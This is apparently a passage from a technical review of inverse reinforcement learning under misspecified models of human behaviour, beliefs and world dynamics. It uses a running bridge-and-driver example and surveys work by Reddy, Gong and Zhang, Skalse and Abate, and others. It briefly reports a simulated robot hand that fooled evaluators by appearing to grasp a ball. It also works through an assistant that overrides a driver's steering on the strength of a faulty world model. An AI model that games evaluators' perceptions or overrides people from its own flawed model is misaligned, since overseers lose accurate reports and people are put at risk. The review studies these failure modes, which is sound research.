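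An important exception appears in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017), which studies a simulated robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders. (In that paper a larger β means more mistakes, whereas here it means fewer.) Under noisy rationality, choices depend only on the product of β and the reward. If the robot picks the reward that best fits the orders, with no prior, halving β doubles the estimated reward and leaves the best action unchanged. If the robot instead averages over a prior, a wrong β can change the best action, because a low β lets the prior outweigh the orders. A wrong β can also mislead the bridge learner, which cannot rescale the whole reward to compensate because it has fixed the penalty per minute at 1.

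*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. None of the robot's hypotheses about what people want includes distance from the table. The usual methods use the push to infer which hypothesis is right, without checking whether any of them is. Bobu and colleagues instead treat a low β as a warning that the robot's hypotheses are inadequate, though a designer could interpret the same value as evidence that the person's behavior is noisy.

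When a learner estimates both reward and noise, it can shift the error from one to the other. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner that infers how much Alice cares about a tedious task. She has nine days to finish it and puts it off until the last possible day. The learner's model allows for random slips but not for procrastination. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. When she then does it, the estimate of how much she cares jumps back to roughly where it began, because the learner now attributes the whole sequence to noise. Both explanations are wrong, and both keep the faulty assumption that people who care about a task do it promptly.

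### A free belief turns the error into a misconception

In the remaining design, the learner holds the driver's values fixed and can adjust only its estimate of T_H. It correctly infers that the driver puts the chance of collapse at 10%, but labels this belief a misconception because its own estimate is 0%. If the bridge is unsound, that label is wrong, even though every number the learner inferred about the driver is right.

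Evans and colleagues' restaurant map includes a Noodle Shop that is closed. A person takes a roundabout route and ends up at the vegetarian café. They may have been avoiding the donut shop, moving at random, or heading for the Noodle Shop without knowing it was closed. Without that last possibility, the learner would draw worse conclusions about what the person likes. But the program treats the closure as a fixed fact, so if the learner infers that the person thinks the shop is open, it must also infer that the person is wrong.

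A learner with free beliefs is therefore the best of the three at explaining the behavior of mistaken people, but it is also the only one that will explicitly model a well-informed person as misinformed.

### More data can make it more confident

A Bayesian learner can become more certain as evidence comes in even when its model is misspecified, meaning that its set of possible explanations does not contain the true one. The probabilities of the explanations in the set must still sum to one, so evidence only shifts probability among them, and one can approach certainty by being less wrong than the rest.

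Suppose the bridge is dangerous only in high wind, and the driver checks the forecast and takes the road on 30% of mornings. The learner's model leaves out wind and contains only two candidates, which it considers equally likely at first. One is a driver who prefers the bridge by 4 and would take the road on 1.8% of mornings. The other is a driver who prefers the road by 6 and would take it on 99.75%. Both are badly wrong, but each morning on the bridge favors the first candidate by a factor of about 400, while each morning on the road favors the second by only about 55. After ten mornings, three of them by road, the odds are about nine trillion to one that the driver prefers the bridge, and ten more mornings with the same split would square those odds. The learner is almost certain that the driver slipped on three mornings out of ten, although its model of this driver predicts slips on less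 than 2% of mornings.

The standard measure of how wrong each candidate is, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the true probabilities q with the candidate's probabilities p:

K(q, p) = Σ q(a) · log(q(a) / p(a)),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. It is zero only if the two match. Here it is 0.61 for the bridge-lover and 3.59 for the road-lover. Each further morning multiplies the odds in favor of the closer candidate by exp(3.59 − 0.61), or about 20, in a typical run. What drives the learner's confidence is the gap between the two divergences. It doesn't matter that neither is zero.

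Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, began the general study of what happens to a learner's posterior, the probabilities it holds after updating, when its model is wrong. He showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a particular set of candidates. If that set contains more than one candidate, the posterior need not converge. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gives conditions under which it converges to a single point. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the analysis to very large models and shows that the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

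These results depend on conditions that a preference learner may not meet. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, mostly assume that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that a single candidate is closest to that distribution, and that the prior gives some weight to candidates near the closest one. They also give examples that need further assumptions. With a short list of candidates, as in the wind example, the result follows mostly from the law of large numbers, with few technicalities.

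A learner that influences the person breaks the assumption that the data distribution stays fixed. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies cases where the mix of actions shifts over time. Berk's result applies directly only when that mix is fixed. Otherwise, the posterior concentrates on explanations close to the best fit for the mix so far, and the best fit can change. If a navigation app's advice changes which routes people drive, it may also change which wrong explanation best fits their choices.

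Sometimes a learner whose candidate models are all wrong doesn't find the one closest to the truth. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to simulated data in which about half the points were noisy and the rest lay exactly on the true line. Their model assumed equal noise at every point. The best candidate was a flat line, and the prior gave it substantial weight. Yet as the data accumulated, the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves that predicted badly. When they removed the mismatch in noise, standard Bayesian inference worked very well.

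They also describe a simpler case in which the learner's confidence is meaningless. A coin is fair, but the learner considers only two equally wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. The numbers of heads and tails will rarely match exactly, and the learner treats any surplus of either as strong evidence. After 400 tosses, there is at least a 32% chance that the learner favors one hypothesis by more than 1,000 to 1.

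Even when a learner converges to the "closest" hypothesis, that hypothesis is closest in predicting behavior, not in describing what the person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. The hypothesis that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A hypothesis that includes the goal but has small errors about how the work leads to it might predict worse, in which case the learner would favor the one that is entirely wrong about what the person wants.

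In the original bridge example, both explanations that remain after ten mornings predict the driver's choices exactly, so there is not even a poor fit to notice.

### In what sense learners blame the human

Under the matched-dynamics assumption, if the reward is flexible enough, IRL infers a reward that makes the behavior sensible. It cannot represent the driver being wrong about the bridge, so it attributes to the driver a preference that the driver does not have. Saying that IRL blames the human would be misleading in this case, because it treats the mistaken behavior as sensible.

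A learner can attribute a discrepancy to human error only if its model has a variable that can represent the error. If the noise level is a free parameter, the learner can infer that the driver is careless, and if the driver's beliefs are free parameters, it can infer that the driver is misinformed. All the standard designs assign the discrepancy to the person, but only some of them infer that the person made a mistake.

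A learner may also treat a sensible choice as an error if the set of rewards it considers is too small. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions that score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on two features. The robot assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of these features. No choice of weights makes the middle action strictly better than both others, so if the person orders it, a robot that acts on its estimate of their preferences will do something else. The person may have had a good reason that involves a third feature. In their simulations, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less often than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order.

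A learner's next recommendation depends heavily on how it explained the discrepancy. Suppose the bridge is unsound. The learner that inferred a taste for roads will recommend the road to this driver, which is the right advice for a bad reason, but it will keep sending everyone else across the bridge. The learner that lowered β and the learner that inferred a misconception will both still recommend the bridge to this driver, and the second may also say that the bridge is safe.

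If the bridge is sound, however, the learner that inferred a misconception gives better advice than the charitable one. A richer account of human error makes a learner more useful when people are wrong, but it also makes the learner more dangerous when its own model is wrong, so it does not improve safety on its own.

### When fixing the dynamics is reasonable

Designers have good reasons to treat the dynamics as known. Steinhardt and Evans consider an expert driver parking a car. A computer can record the driver's actions and the car's position, and a simulator can supply the dynamics. Engineers can test the simulator against real cars without asking what any driver wants. Treating the dynamics as known also leaves the learner with a much smaller problem. The case is weaker for data such as videos or history books, where nobody supplies the dynamics.

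The opposite policy is also dangerous. A learner that freely revised its map to fit people's behavior would adopt their misconceptions and mark every popular but groundless fear as a hazard. The second learner in the table gave its own error a probability of one third only because its designer had set the prior for that error at 0.05, the same as for the alternatives. That prior is far too high for a well-surveyed bridge.

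This argument supports a small prior probability of learner error, but not a prior of zero. If the designer sets it at 0.0001 and leaves unusual preference and false belief at 0.05 each, then after ten trips by road the learner assigns a probability of about 0.1% to its own model being wrong. For practical purposes, it behaves like a learner that has ruled this out. But if an engineer then reports cracks that are 1,000 times more likely in an unsound bridge than in a sound one, the probability of learner error rises to 50%. With a prior of zero, it would stay at zero after any number of such reports.

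A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong in the cases that matter. A simulator can model a car's steering almost perfectly and omit the bridge ahead. A map can be right about 99.9% of roads, but the roads that local people avoid for no apparent reason are not a random sample. If people's fears track real dangers even loosely, the map will be wrong about these roads more often than about others. When a driver avoids one of them, a learner that treats the map as fixed will revise its model of the driver instead of correcting the map.

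## Estimating a person's mistaken beliefs from behavior

If a driver avoids a safe bridge because they fear it will collapse, a helpful assistant has to recognize that fear by estimating T_H, the driver's model of the world, and comparing it with its own model. Several algorithms can do this, and at least one has helped people in an experiment. But these algorithms need a standard for what is true, which is usually the assistant's own model. If that model is wrong, the assistant can replace a person's correct action with a dangerous one.

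### Beliefs change the feedback people give

The most direct evidence that beliefs distort the feedback a learner receives comes from an experiment in which Shaheen and colleagues had people plan an elf's route over ground described as stable or slippery. For each map, the researchers computed good routes for stable ground and for slippery ground, where an elf on a tile next to a hole had a one-in-three chance of slipping toward the hole. Both calculations used rewards of −1 for each step, +10 for the cookie and −100 for a hole. For all three kinds of feedback (comparisons, corrections and stops), the score measured how much closer people's routes were to the slippery-ground routes than to the stable-ground ones.

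Before these games, participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. With these ratings, the researchers could separate the effect the instructions had by changing perceived risk from their other effects.

| How the ground looked | Effect through perceived risk | 95% interval | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grassy | −0.593 | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.475 |
| Icy | −0.327 | −0.547 to −0.149 | −0.662 |

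The numbers are in standard deviations. They are negative because people who read that the ground was stable let the elf walk closer to the holes. The two effects through perceived risk could easily differ by chance, since the 95% interval for their difference runs from −0.641 to 0.102.

The remaining effect is harder to interpret. A single question on a five-point scale may have missed part of what people believed. Some participants may also have just gone along with the instructions. To discourage this, the researchers worded the instructions as facts about the ground, but the version about slippery ground opened with "BE CAREFUL!"

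The researchers did not train a reward learner on the feedback, so the study does not measure how wrong the inferred values would have been. The experiment shows that a false belief can cause a mismatch, but because the researchers planted the beliefs themselves, it does not show how often this happens in ordinary life.

People also have beliefs about the machine they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a study in which participants compared pairs of clips from a driving simulator. All the clips showed legal driving, but one in each pair was faster and left less room for error. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than those who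 had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

The effect was small. Across all pairs of one person from each of these two groups, the share in which the person who saw the crash was more cautious was 31 percentage points higher than the share in which that person was less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

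Whether such a belief is mistaken depends on how well the car will drive after training, which nobody knows for certain when collecting the preferences. A car that wobbles should avoid a short route along a cliff, even though that route would be best for a car that never slips. The researchers tested the effect of these beliefs in a simulated grid with cliffs, varying how often the trained agent moved at random and how often a simulated labeler thought it did. At a noise level of 50%, a labeler who knew about the noise produced an agent with an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a labeler who assumed flawless execution. At a noise level of 10%, however, the labeler who wrongly assumed no noise did better, with a return of 3.11 compared with 1.47.

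Evaluators can be wrong about what an AI has already done, too. In an early experiment, people watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the person thought they saw, which here is a successful grasp. They assume that people judge behavior by its features:

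rating = Σ (how strongly the person believes a feature is present) × (how much they value it)

A learner that has an accurate model of a person's beliefs can infer their values, provided that the examples are varied enough. In one example, an evaluator approves a block of code without noticing that it contains a security flaw. If the evaluator never notices a flaw in any of the code they rate, their ratings are equally consistent with liking security flaws and hating them. Their rating of one more block, with a flaw they do notice, is enough to show which is true. The earlier approval then doesn't mislead the learner, because the learner accounts for the evaluator having overlooked the flaw.

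The results are theoretical and assume a lot. The learner needs a model of which flaws the code contains and which ones the person saw, or at least a model broad enough to include the right answer. Lang and Forré suggest building this model from a large pretrained AI model. The older approach is to estimate people's beliefs from their behavior.

### Learning the person's model from tasks with known goals

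Different combinations of beliefs and values can result in the same behavior, so Reddy and colleagues give people training tasks with goals the researchers have set, such as landing a spacecraft between two flags. Because the goal is known, the algorithm attributes consistently clumsy behavior to a mistaken belief about how the controls work.

Each training task i has a known reward function R_i. The person's beliefs, T_H, are the same in every task. The algorithm assumes that people are noisily rational and that the value they place on each action, Q_i, follows from T_H:

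Q_i(s,a) = Σ T_H(s'|s,a) · [R_i(s,a,s') + γ V_i(s')]

This equation, called the soft Bellman equation, has the same form as the earlier equation for the value of an action. Ordinary IRL solves it for the reward, but here the reward is known and the dynamics are the unknown.

Let δ_i(s,a) be the left side of that equation minus the right side. The algorithm adjusts T_H, along with a separate Q_i for each task, to make this total as small as possible:

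−Σ log π_i(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s,a)²

The first part shrinks as the fitted values make the actions people took more probable. Minimizing it alone would reveal nothing about beliefs, because some set of values fits any behavior. The second part penalizes values that do not follow from the known reward and T_H, with ρ setting the size of the penalty. Minimizing both parts together therefore favors explaining an odd but regular action with dynamics under which it makes sense.

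Several versions of T_H may still fit the person's behavior equally well. With a single training task, one version that fits is that the person believes every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets, so that one set of beliefs has to explain the person's actions in all of them.

They also try a restriction called the action intent prior. It assumes that people are wrong about which action does what, rather than about what can happen at all, and it builds T_H out of the real dynamics:

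T_H(s'|s,a) = Σ T_real(s'|s,b) · f(b|s,a)

When the person takes action a, they expect the real effect of action b, and the algorithm has to learn only f(b|s,a), the probability of each such confusion. For someone who presses left and expects the result of pressing down, f(down|s,left) is 1.

The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated users who had mixed up the four movement keys of a 7 × 7 grid. More training tasks gave more accurate estimates of T_H. The action intent prior helped when users confused the keys in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the confusion changed from cell to cell. In another simulation, a user thought that the arrow keys controlled an object's velocity when they controlled its acceleration. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user believed inertia did not exist.

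Given the estimated T_H, a standard IRL algorithm learned accurate rewards from behavior that had previously led it to inaccurate ones. A variant that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues note that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that in practice the beliefs are then usually too hard to learn.

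### From the intended outcome to the right action

An assistant can use T_H even when it does not know the person's current goal. When the person takes an action h, the assistant infers what they expected to happen, and then takes whichever action would bring that about in the real world. Formally, it picks the action a that minimizes

D( T_H(·|s,h) ‖ T_real(·|s,a) ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Here it measures how far the real outcomes of a are from the outcomes the person expected. This is the transfer step, because it carries the person's intention over from their own model into the real dynamics.

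Twelve people tried the assistant in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine training tasks had a different landing site, and each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without it. On their own, players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. In the algorithm's best fit to their play, they expected the game to run slower than it did.

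Help raised the success rate and lowered the crash rate, and both changes were very unlikely to be due to chance (F(1,11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, with p < 0.0001 for both). Players rated their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" at 2.75 out of 7 without help and 5.25 with it. Their agreement that they had landed between the flags rose from 1.92 to 4.00, the midpoint of the scale, so the game was still hard. Assisted players made 84 actions a minute instead of 18, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%.

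This is good evidence that the assistance worked, but weaker evidence that players held the belief the algorithm ascribed to them. Nobody knows their true beliefs, so there was nothing to check the estimate against. They may have understood the physics but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. The experiment had no condition in which an assistant simply made the craft gentler to fly, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from modeling beliefs.

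The help also did not depend much on the individual player. Each player's assistant used a model fitted to earlier players, and a model later fitted to that player alone was the same. A misconception that everyone shares is much easier to estimate than one specific to a single person, such as a driver's fear of a particular bridge.

### Inferring values and beliefs together

Outside a laboratory, a learner seldom gets tasks with known goals. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, do without them and infer values and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot. They assume that each person imagines what the robot ought to do, given what the person values and what they think the robot is capable of. The person then rates the robot by how closely it matches. If π is the imagined policy, the predicted rating of a demonstration with n steps is

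highest possible rating × [π(a₁|s₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · … · π(aₙ|sₙ)]^(1/n).

The learner uses one probability distribution over possible values and another over possible beliefs. It repeatedly draws samples from both, computes the ratings each sample predicts, and shifts the distributions toward samples whose predictions match the real ratings.

In one simulation, the person thought that the robot's up and down controls were reversed. The error in the learned rewards was 12.17 with this method, and 26.72 when the same algorithm assumed that the person knew the true dynamics. Under that assumption, the estimates moved in the opposite direction from the true preferences, as if the person wanted the robot to reach the place they most wanted it to avoid.

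In the user study, a robot fetches coffee. When it rains, the robot can either get wet or carry an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. Some participants rated a humanoid robot and others a mobile robot, with 12 valid responses for each. Before seeing any demonstrations, the humanoid group thought their robot was more likely to spill coffee while holding an umbrella than the mobile group did (3.58 out of 5, compared with 2.92), and cared more about it getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83).

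The learner recovered both differences from the ratings. When the researchers fixed the beliefs at the true dynamics, the learner inferred that people cared *less* about the humanoid getting wet. This is probably because people gave low ratings in both kinds of situation, and a learner that cannot represent people overestimating the risk of spilling must attribute the whole pattern to their preferences.

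The groups were small and the differences modest (p = 0.047 for spilling and 0.027 for getting wet). The researchers also chose the "true" figure for spilling themselves. They made the humanoid the steadier of the two, which participants could not have known when they answered. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that different combinations of values and beliefs can fit the same ratings, so the answer depends partly on the form they chose for the distributions.

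### How accurate to assume people are

A learner can narrow the possibilities by assuming that people are mostly right about the world. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* takes this assumption furthest by treating the person's model as correct. People's choices are then evidence about the dynamics. If local drivers avoid a bridge, for example, the learner can revise its own estimate of the bridge's safety.

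Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the strength of this assumption adjustable. Their learner looks for the values and beliefs that maximize

Σ log π(a|s) + λ Σ log T_H(s'|s,a).

The first sum measures how well the values and beliefs explain what people did, and the second measures how well the beliefs predict what happened next in the recorded data. The number λ sets how accurate the learner assumes people's beliefs to be. When λ is near zero, the learner can attribute to people any beliefs that would explain their behavior, but when it is large, those beliefs have to agree with the records.

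The researchers tried three settings on a 5 × 5 grid, where an expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. With λ = 10, the learner gave the true goal a weight of 0.41, out of a total of 1 shared among all the squares. With λ = 0.001, the weight was 0.21, and the learner inferred that the expert wrongly believed it could move diagonally, mostly toward the goal. The learner had attributed some of the expert's determination to optimism about how easy the goal was to reach.

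The two versions of the algorithm outperformed the alternatives on six of nine benchmark tests with simulated moving bodies. Wei and colleagues did not test the algorithm on people with biased beliefs, and they name that as a direction for future work.

The bridge example shows what λ does. Suppose the driver's values are held fixed and the learner is deciding whether the driver thinks the chance of collapse is 10% or zero. Each morning the driver takes the road adds about 4 to the total in favor of the 10% belief. Each recorded safe crossing by someone else subtracts 0.105λ, because a person who expected a collapse 10% of the time would have found that crossing slightly surprising. Canceling one trip by road takes 38 safe crossings when λ = 1 and four when λ = 10.

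That is reasonable if the records are up to date. But if most of them come from before the bridge cracked, a large λ will make the learner infer that the driver thinks the bridge is safe. Once the values are free to vary again, it will infer that the driver likes the road.

If the data contain no crossings, the second sum does not constrain what the driver believes about the bridge. Wei and colleagues show that with a large λ, the fitted dynamics then predict poor outcomes for whatever the experts never did. Their learner plans with these dynamics, so it tends to stay off the bridge too. It can end up with a safe route without identifying why the local drivers chose it.

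*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates the preferences of language models in a similar way. The models played three games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. The researchers inferred each model's values and its decision-making flaws together, including flaws such as short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat its last move, and random lapses. This joint estimate predicted new choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning.

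Abels and colleagues point out that a model might also cooperate because it has misjudged its partner. But their method computes the value of each move from the known rules of the game and an assumed policy for the partner. If a model expected its partner to depart from that policy, the method would have to count that belief as a preference or a flaw in decision-making.

### When the learner's model is the wrong one

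The methods for people's behavior differ in what they take as given.

| Method | The person's values | The person's model | The real dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* | Estimated | Assumed correct | Estimated |
| Reddy and colleagues | Known in training tasks | Estimated | Assumed known |
| Gong and Zhang | Estimated | Estimated | Assumed known |
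| Wei and colleagues | Estimated | Estimated | Taken from recorded outcomes |

Treating the real dynamics as known is reasonable in Lunar Lander, because the game's physics is a computer program. It is also reasonable in some teaching software, because the designers know the right answers in a subject like algebra. Reddy and colleagues mention earlier systems that infer a student's misconceptions to give personalized hints. An assistant on a public road has only its own model, T_R, so it has to use T_R wherever the formulas use the real dynamics.

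Suppose the bridge is sound but a steady wind blows across it from the left. The learner's model leaves out the wind, but the driver knows about it and steers slightly left to stay in the middle of the lane. The car can end up at the left edge, in the middle or at the right edge. Each way of steering has a 90% chance of leading to one of these positions and a 5% chance of leading to each of the other two. The table shows the most likely position.

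| Steering | In reality and in the driver's model | In the learner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Middle | Left edge |
| Straight | Right edge | Middle |
| Right | Right edge | Right edge |

The learner has observed this driver on earlier trips, when the goal was to stay in the middle. It correctly infers that the driver expects steering left to keep the car there. According to T_R, steering left leads to the left edge, so the learner concludes that the driver believes in a wind that does not exist, even though the driver understands the road perfectly.

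On the next trip the driver steers left again, and the assistant carries out the transfer step. It compares the outcome that the driver expects with what T_R predicts for each action it could take:

- steering left: D = 0.85 × log 18 ≈ 2.46
- steering straight: D = 0
- steering right: D = 0.85 × log 18 ≈ 2.46

Steering straight matches perfectly, so the assistant overrides the driver and steers straight. The wind then has a 90% chance of pushing the car to the right edge, compared with 5% if the assistant had done nothing.

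The learner estimated T_H exactly and made no arithmetic errors. Its only error was in T_R. If the driver had imagined the wind, the learner would have made the same correction from the same numbers, and the car would have stayed in its lane.

| Situation | Chance of staying in the middle without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| No wind, and the driver imagines one | 5% | 90% |
| Wind, and the learner's model omits it | 90% | 5% |

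The driver cannot fix this by steering differently, because no command makes the car steer left, the only action likely to keep it in the middle. The assistant converts "left" into straight and both "straight" and "right" into right, because it infers that the driver expects those actions to lead to the right edge.

In the original bridge example, where the bridge has a 10% chance of collapse and the driver knows it, the transfer step does less damage. The driver and the learner disagree about the bridge, but the driver chooses the road, and they agree about where the road leads, so the assistant does not interfere. It would go wrong only if it planned the route itself, because it would combine the driver's real values with its own faulty map and pick the bridge.

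The action intent prior can remove even this protection. It builds T_H only from outcomes that the learner's model allows, and this learner's model does not allow the bridge to collapse. Whatever confusion the learner ascribes to the driver, that confusion cannot include a fear of collapse. The learner must still explain why someone who dislikes long trips keeps taking the longer route.

The best remaining explanation is that the driver has mixed up the two turnings and expects the road to be the two-minute route. That would make the road seem better by 4, so the learner would predict the road on 98.2% of mornings, close to the actual 99.75%. In the transfer step, the assistant then follows the driver's supposed intention and takes them over the bridge when they turn toward the road.

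More training tasks would help here. If the driver also turns toward the road to reach a bakery on it, they clearly know which turning is which. If the designer also drops the action intent prior, the algorithm can find the driver's actual reason for avoiding the bridge, a well-founded fear of collapse, but will then record it as a misconception.

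## How errors in the learner's model distort the values it infers

No designer gets a model of people, or of a road network, exactly right. This would matter little if small mistakes in the model caused only small mistakes in the inferred values, and every improvement to the model would then make those values more accurate. Researchers have proved that this holds in some settings and that small mistakes can cause large ones in others. Which result applies depends on what the learner leaves free to vary and on how one measures the distance between two reward functions.

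### A small error in the right place

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small bias in a person's behavior can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. The proof uses adversarial biases, chosen to do as much damage as possible, but in the bridge example an ordinary habit is enough to cause a large error.

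Suppose the driver prefers the road by 6. With β = 1, noisy rationality predicts that this driver will slip and cross the bridge about once in 400 mornings. The real driver is more careful than that and slips once in 10,000. The model's prediction is off by only a quarter of a percentage point, but the preference that best fits the behavior is 9.2 instead of 6. If the driver never slips, no finite preference is large enough. Near certainty, a minute change in behavior corresponds to a large change in reward. (A prior would keep the estimate finite, but then the estimate would depend heavily on the prior.)

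Dragan discussed the result in a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, and said that noisy rationality is "completely wrong" as a description of people, though it can be useful. Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behavior, so alignment can look hopeless if a small error in the wrong place can make a nearly correct model produce catastrophically bad rewards.

### When a better model guarantees better values

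Hong and colleagues also found that the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model if the model is log-concave. A model is log-concave if a graph of the logarithm of the probability it gives to a choice, plotted against the numbers that define the reward function, never bends upward. It is strongly log-concave if the graph bends downward everywhere by at least some amount c.

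A version of the guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let θ\* be the person's true reward parameters and θ̂ the ones that best fit unlimited data. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts for someone with parameters θ\*. Then

‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · K.

The bound holds because θ̂ maximizes the model's score, which is the average log-probability it gives to the person's choices. Even a perfect model of the person would score only K higher than the learner's model does at θ\*, so moving from θ\* to θ̂ can raise the score by at most K. Strong log-concavity means that the score falls by at least c/2 times the squared distance from θ̂. The squared distance between θ̂ and θ\* is therefore at most 2K/c.

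The bound depends heavily on c, which for a driver with two routes is the smallest value of P(road) × P(bridge) over all the preferences the learner considers. For the driver who never slips, K is 0.0025. If preferences can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, c is 0.000045, and the bound guarantees only that the estimate is within about 10 of the truth. If preferences had to lie between −1 and 1, c would be 0.2, and a model error of the same size could move the estimate by at most 0.16. The guarantee is therefore strong for people who are nearly undecided and almost useless for people who nearly always do the same thing.

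Noisy rationality is log-concave for single choices when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It is not necessarily log-concave in longer tasks, where an action's value depends on the best choices available later. In the talk, Dragan said that log-concavity is probably not true of human behavior, "but almost", and concluded that better human models will likely lead to better reward models.

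Some empirical evidence supports this. Hong and colleagues report that experiments in discrete and continuous control tasks, with simulated and human data, supported their theory. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also cite a study by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behavior caused large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the models improved. But better models are hard to build. Dragan said that years of work on them had brought very little progress, and hopes that large AI models' understanding of human behavior will help.

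In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call strong log-concavity, the condition behind Hong and colleagues' positive result, opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. They also object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward function, when in most real cases many fit equally well.

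### What counts as a wrong reward

They also object to measuring the error by the difference between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing what the person should do. Conversely, a driver who prefers the bridge by 0.01 and one who prefers the road by 0.01 have almost the same numbers but want opposite things. They also behave almost the same way, taking the road on 49.75% and 50.25% of mornings.

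Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. Their distance, called STARC, is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. A small distance guarantees that optimizing the inferred reward will not produce much worse results under the true reward, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

Under this measure, a tiny error in behavior can reverse the whole ranking near indifference, even though the bound based on log-concavity is strongest there. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, including noisy rationality, can guarantee a small STARC distance after even a tiny change in behavior. Excluding reward functions that are small overall does not help, because most of a reward function's size can lie in parts that affect no choice. How much this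 matters depends on the stakes. A learner that sends a nearly indifferent driver the wrong way has the ranking backwards but leaves the driver only 0.01 worse off.

Their definition of robustness uses two behavioral models, f and g, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. The person acts according to g, and the learner assumes f. If the true reward function is R\*, the learner observes g(R\*) and settles on some reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*). The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if R_h is always within a distance ε of R\*. There are three further conditions:

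- f must also keep the error within ε when it is the correct model.
- g must never produce behavior that f cannot explain.
- f and g must differ, since otherwise nothing is misspecified.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that when a learner assumes noisy rationality, a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards, so the ranking of policies stays the same unless the designer has already fixed the size of some rewards. No other error always preserves the full ranking. If the learner only needs to identify the best policies, it can tolerate any behavior in which people take every action occasionally and the best actions most often. A learner that assumes people always choose optimally cannot tolerate any error in that assumption.

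A wrong discount factor is much worse. Suppose the learner uses γ = 0.9, and a new reward function gives 90 more than the old one for the first leg of a journey and 100 less for the second. At γ = 0.9 the changes cancel (90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0), so the learner cannot tell the two reward functions apart. But for someone with γ = 0.95, the changes make the journey worth 5 less. Multiplying both changes by 100 makes it worth 500 less, which can outweigh everything else the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that, because of such cases, no error in γ is small enough to be safe if actions have some effect on what happens next. Yet designers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

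### A theorem about wrong dynamics

The result for dynamics is the most relevant to the bridge. It concerns behavioral models, such as optimal choice and noisy rationality, that depend on an action's outcomes only through their expected reward. Such a model predicts the same behavior if one moves reward from one possible outcome of an action to another while keeping the action's expected reward unchanged.

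In the notation used here, the theorem states:

*Let f be a behavioral model with this property under whatever dynamics it uses. If T_R ≠ T_H, then f with dynamics T_R is not ε-robust to misspecification with f with dynamics T_H, for any ε below 0.5. This holds whichever dynamics and discount factor one uses to compute the STARC distance.*

The two models of the world may differ by any amount, however small, and for only one action in one state. An example with three drivers shows why this causes trouble. Each driver believes the bridge has a 10% chance of collapse and values the road at −6.

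| Driver | Reward if the bridge holds | Reward if it collapses | Value of the bridge at 10% | Value of the bridge at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears a collapse | −2 | −102 | −12 | −2 |
| Dislikes the bridge itself | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Enjoys bridges but dreads a collapse | +8 | −192 | −12 | +8 |

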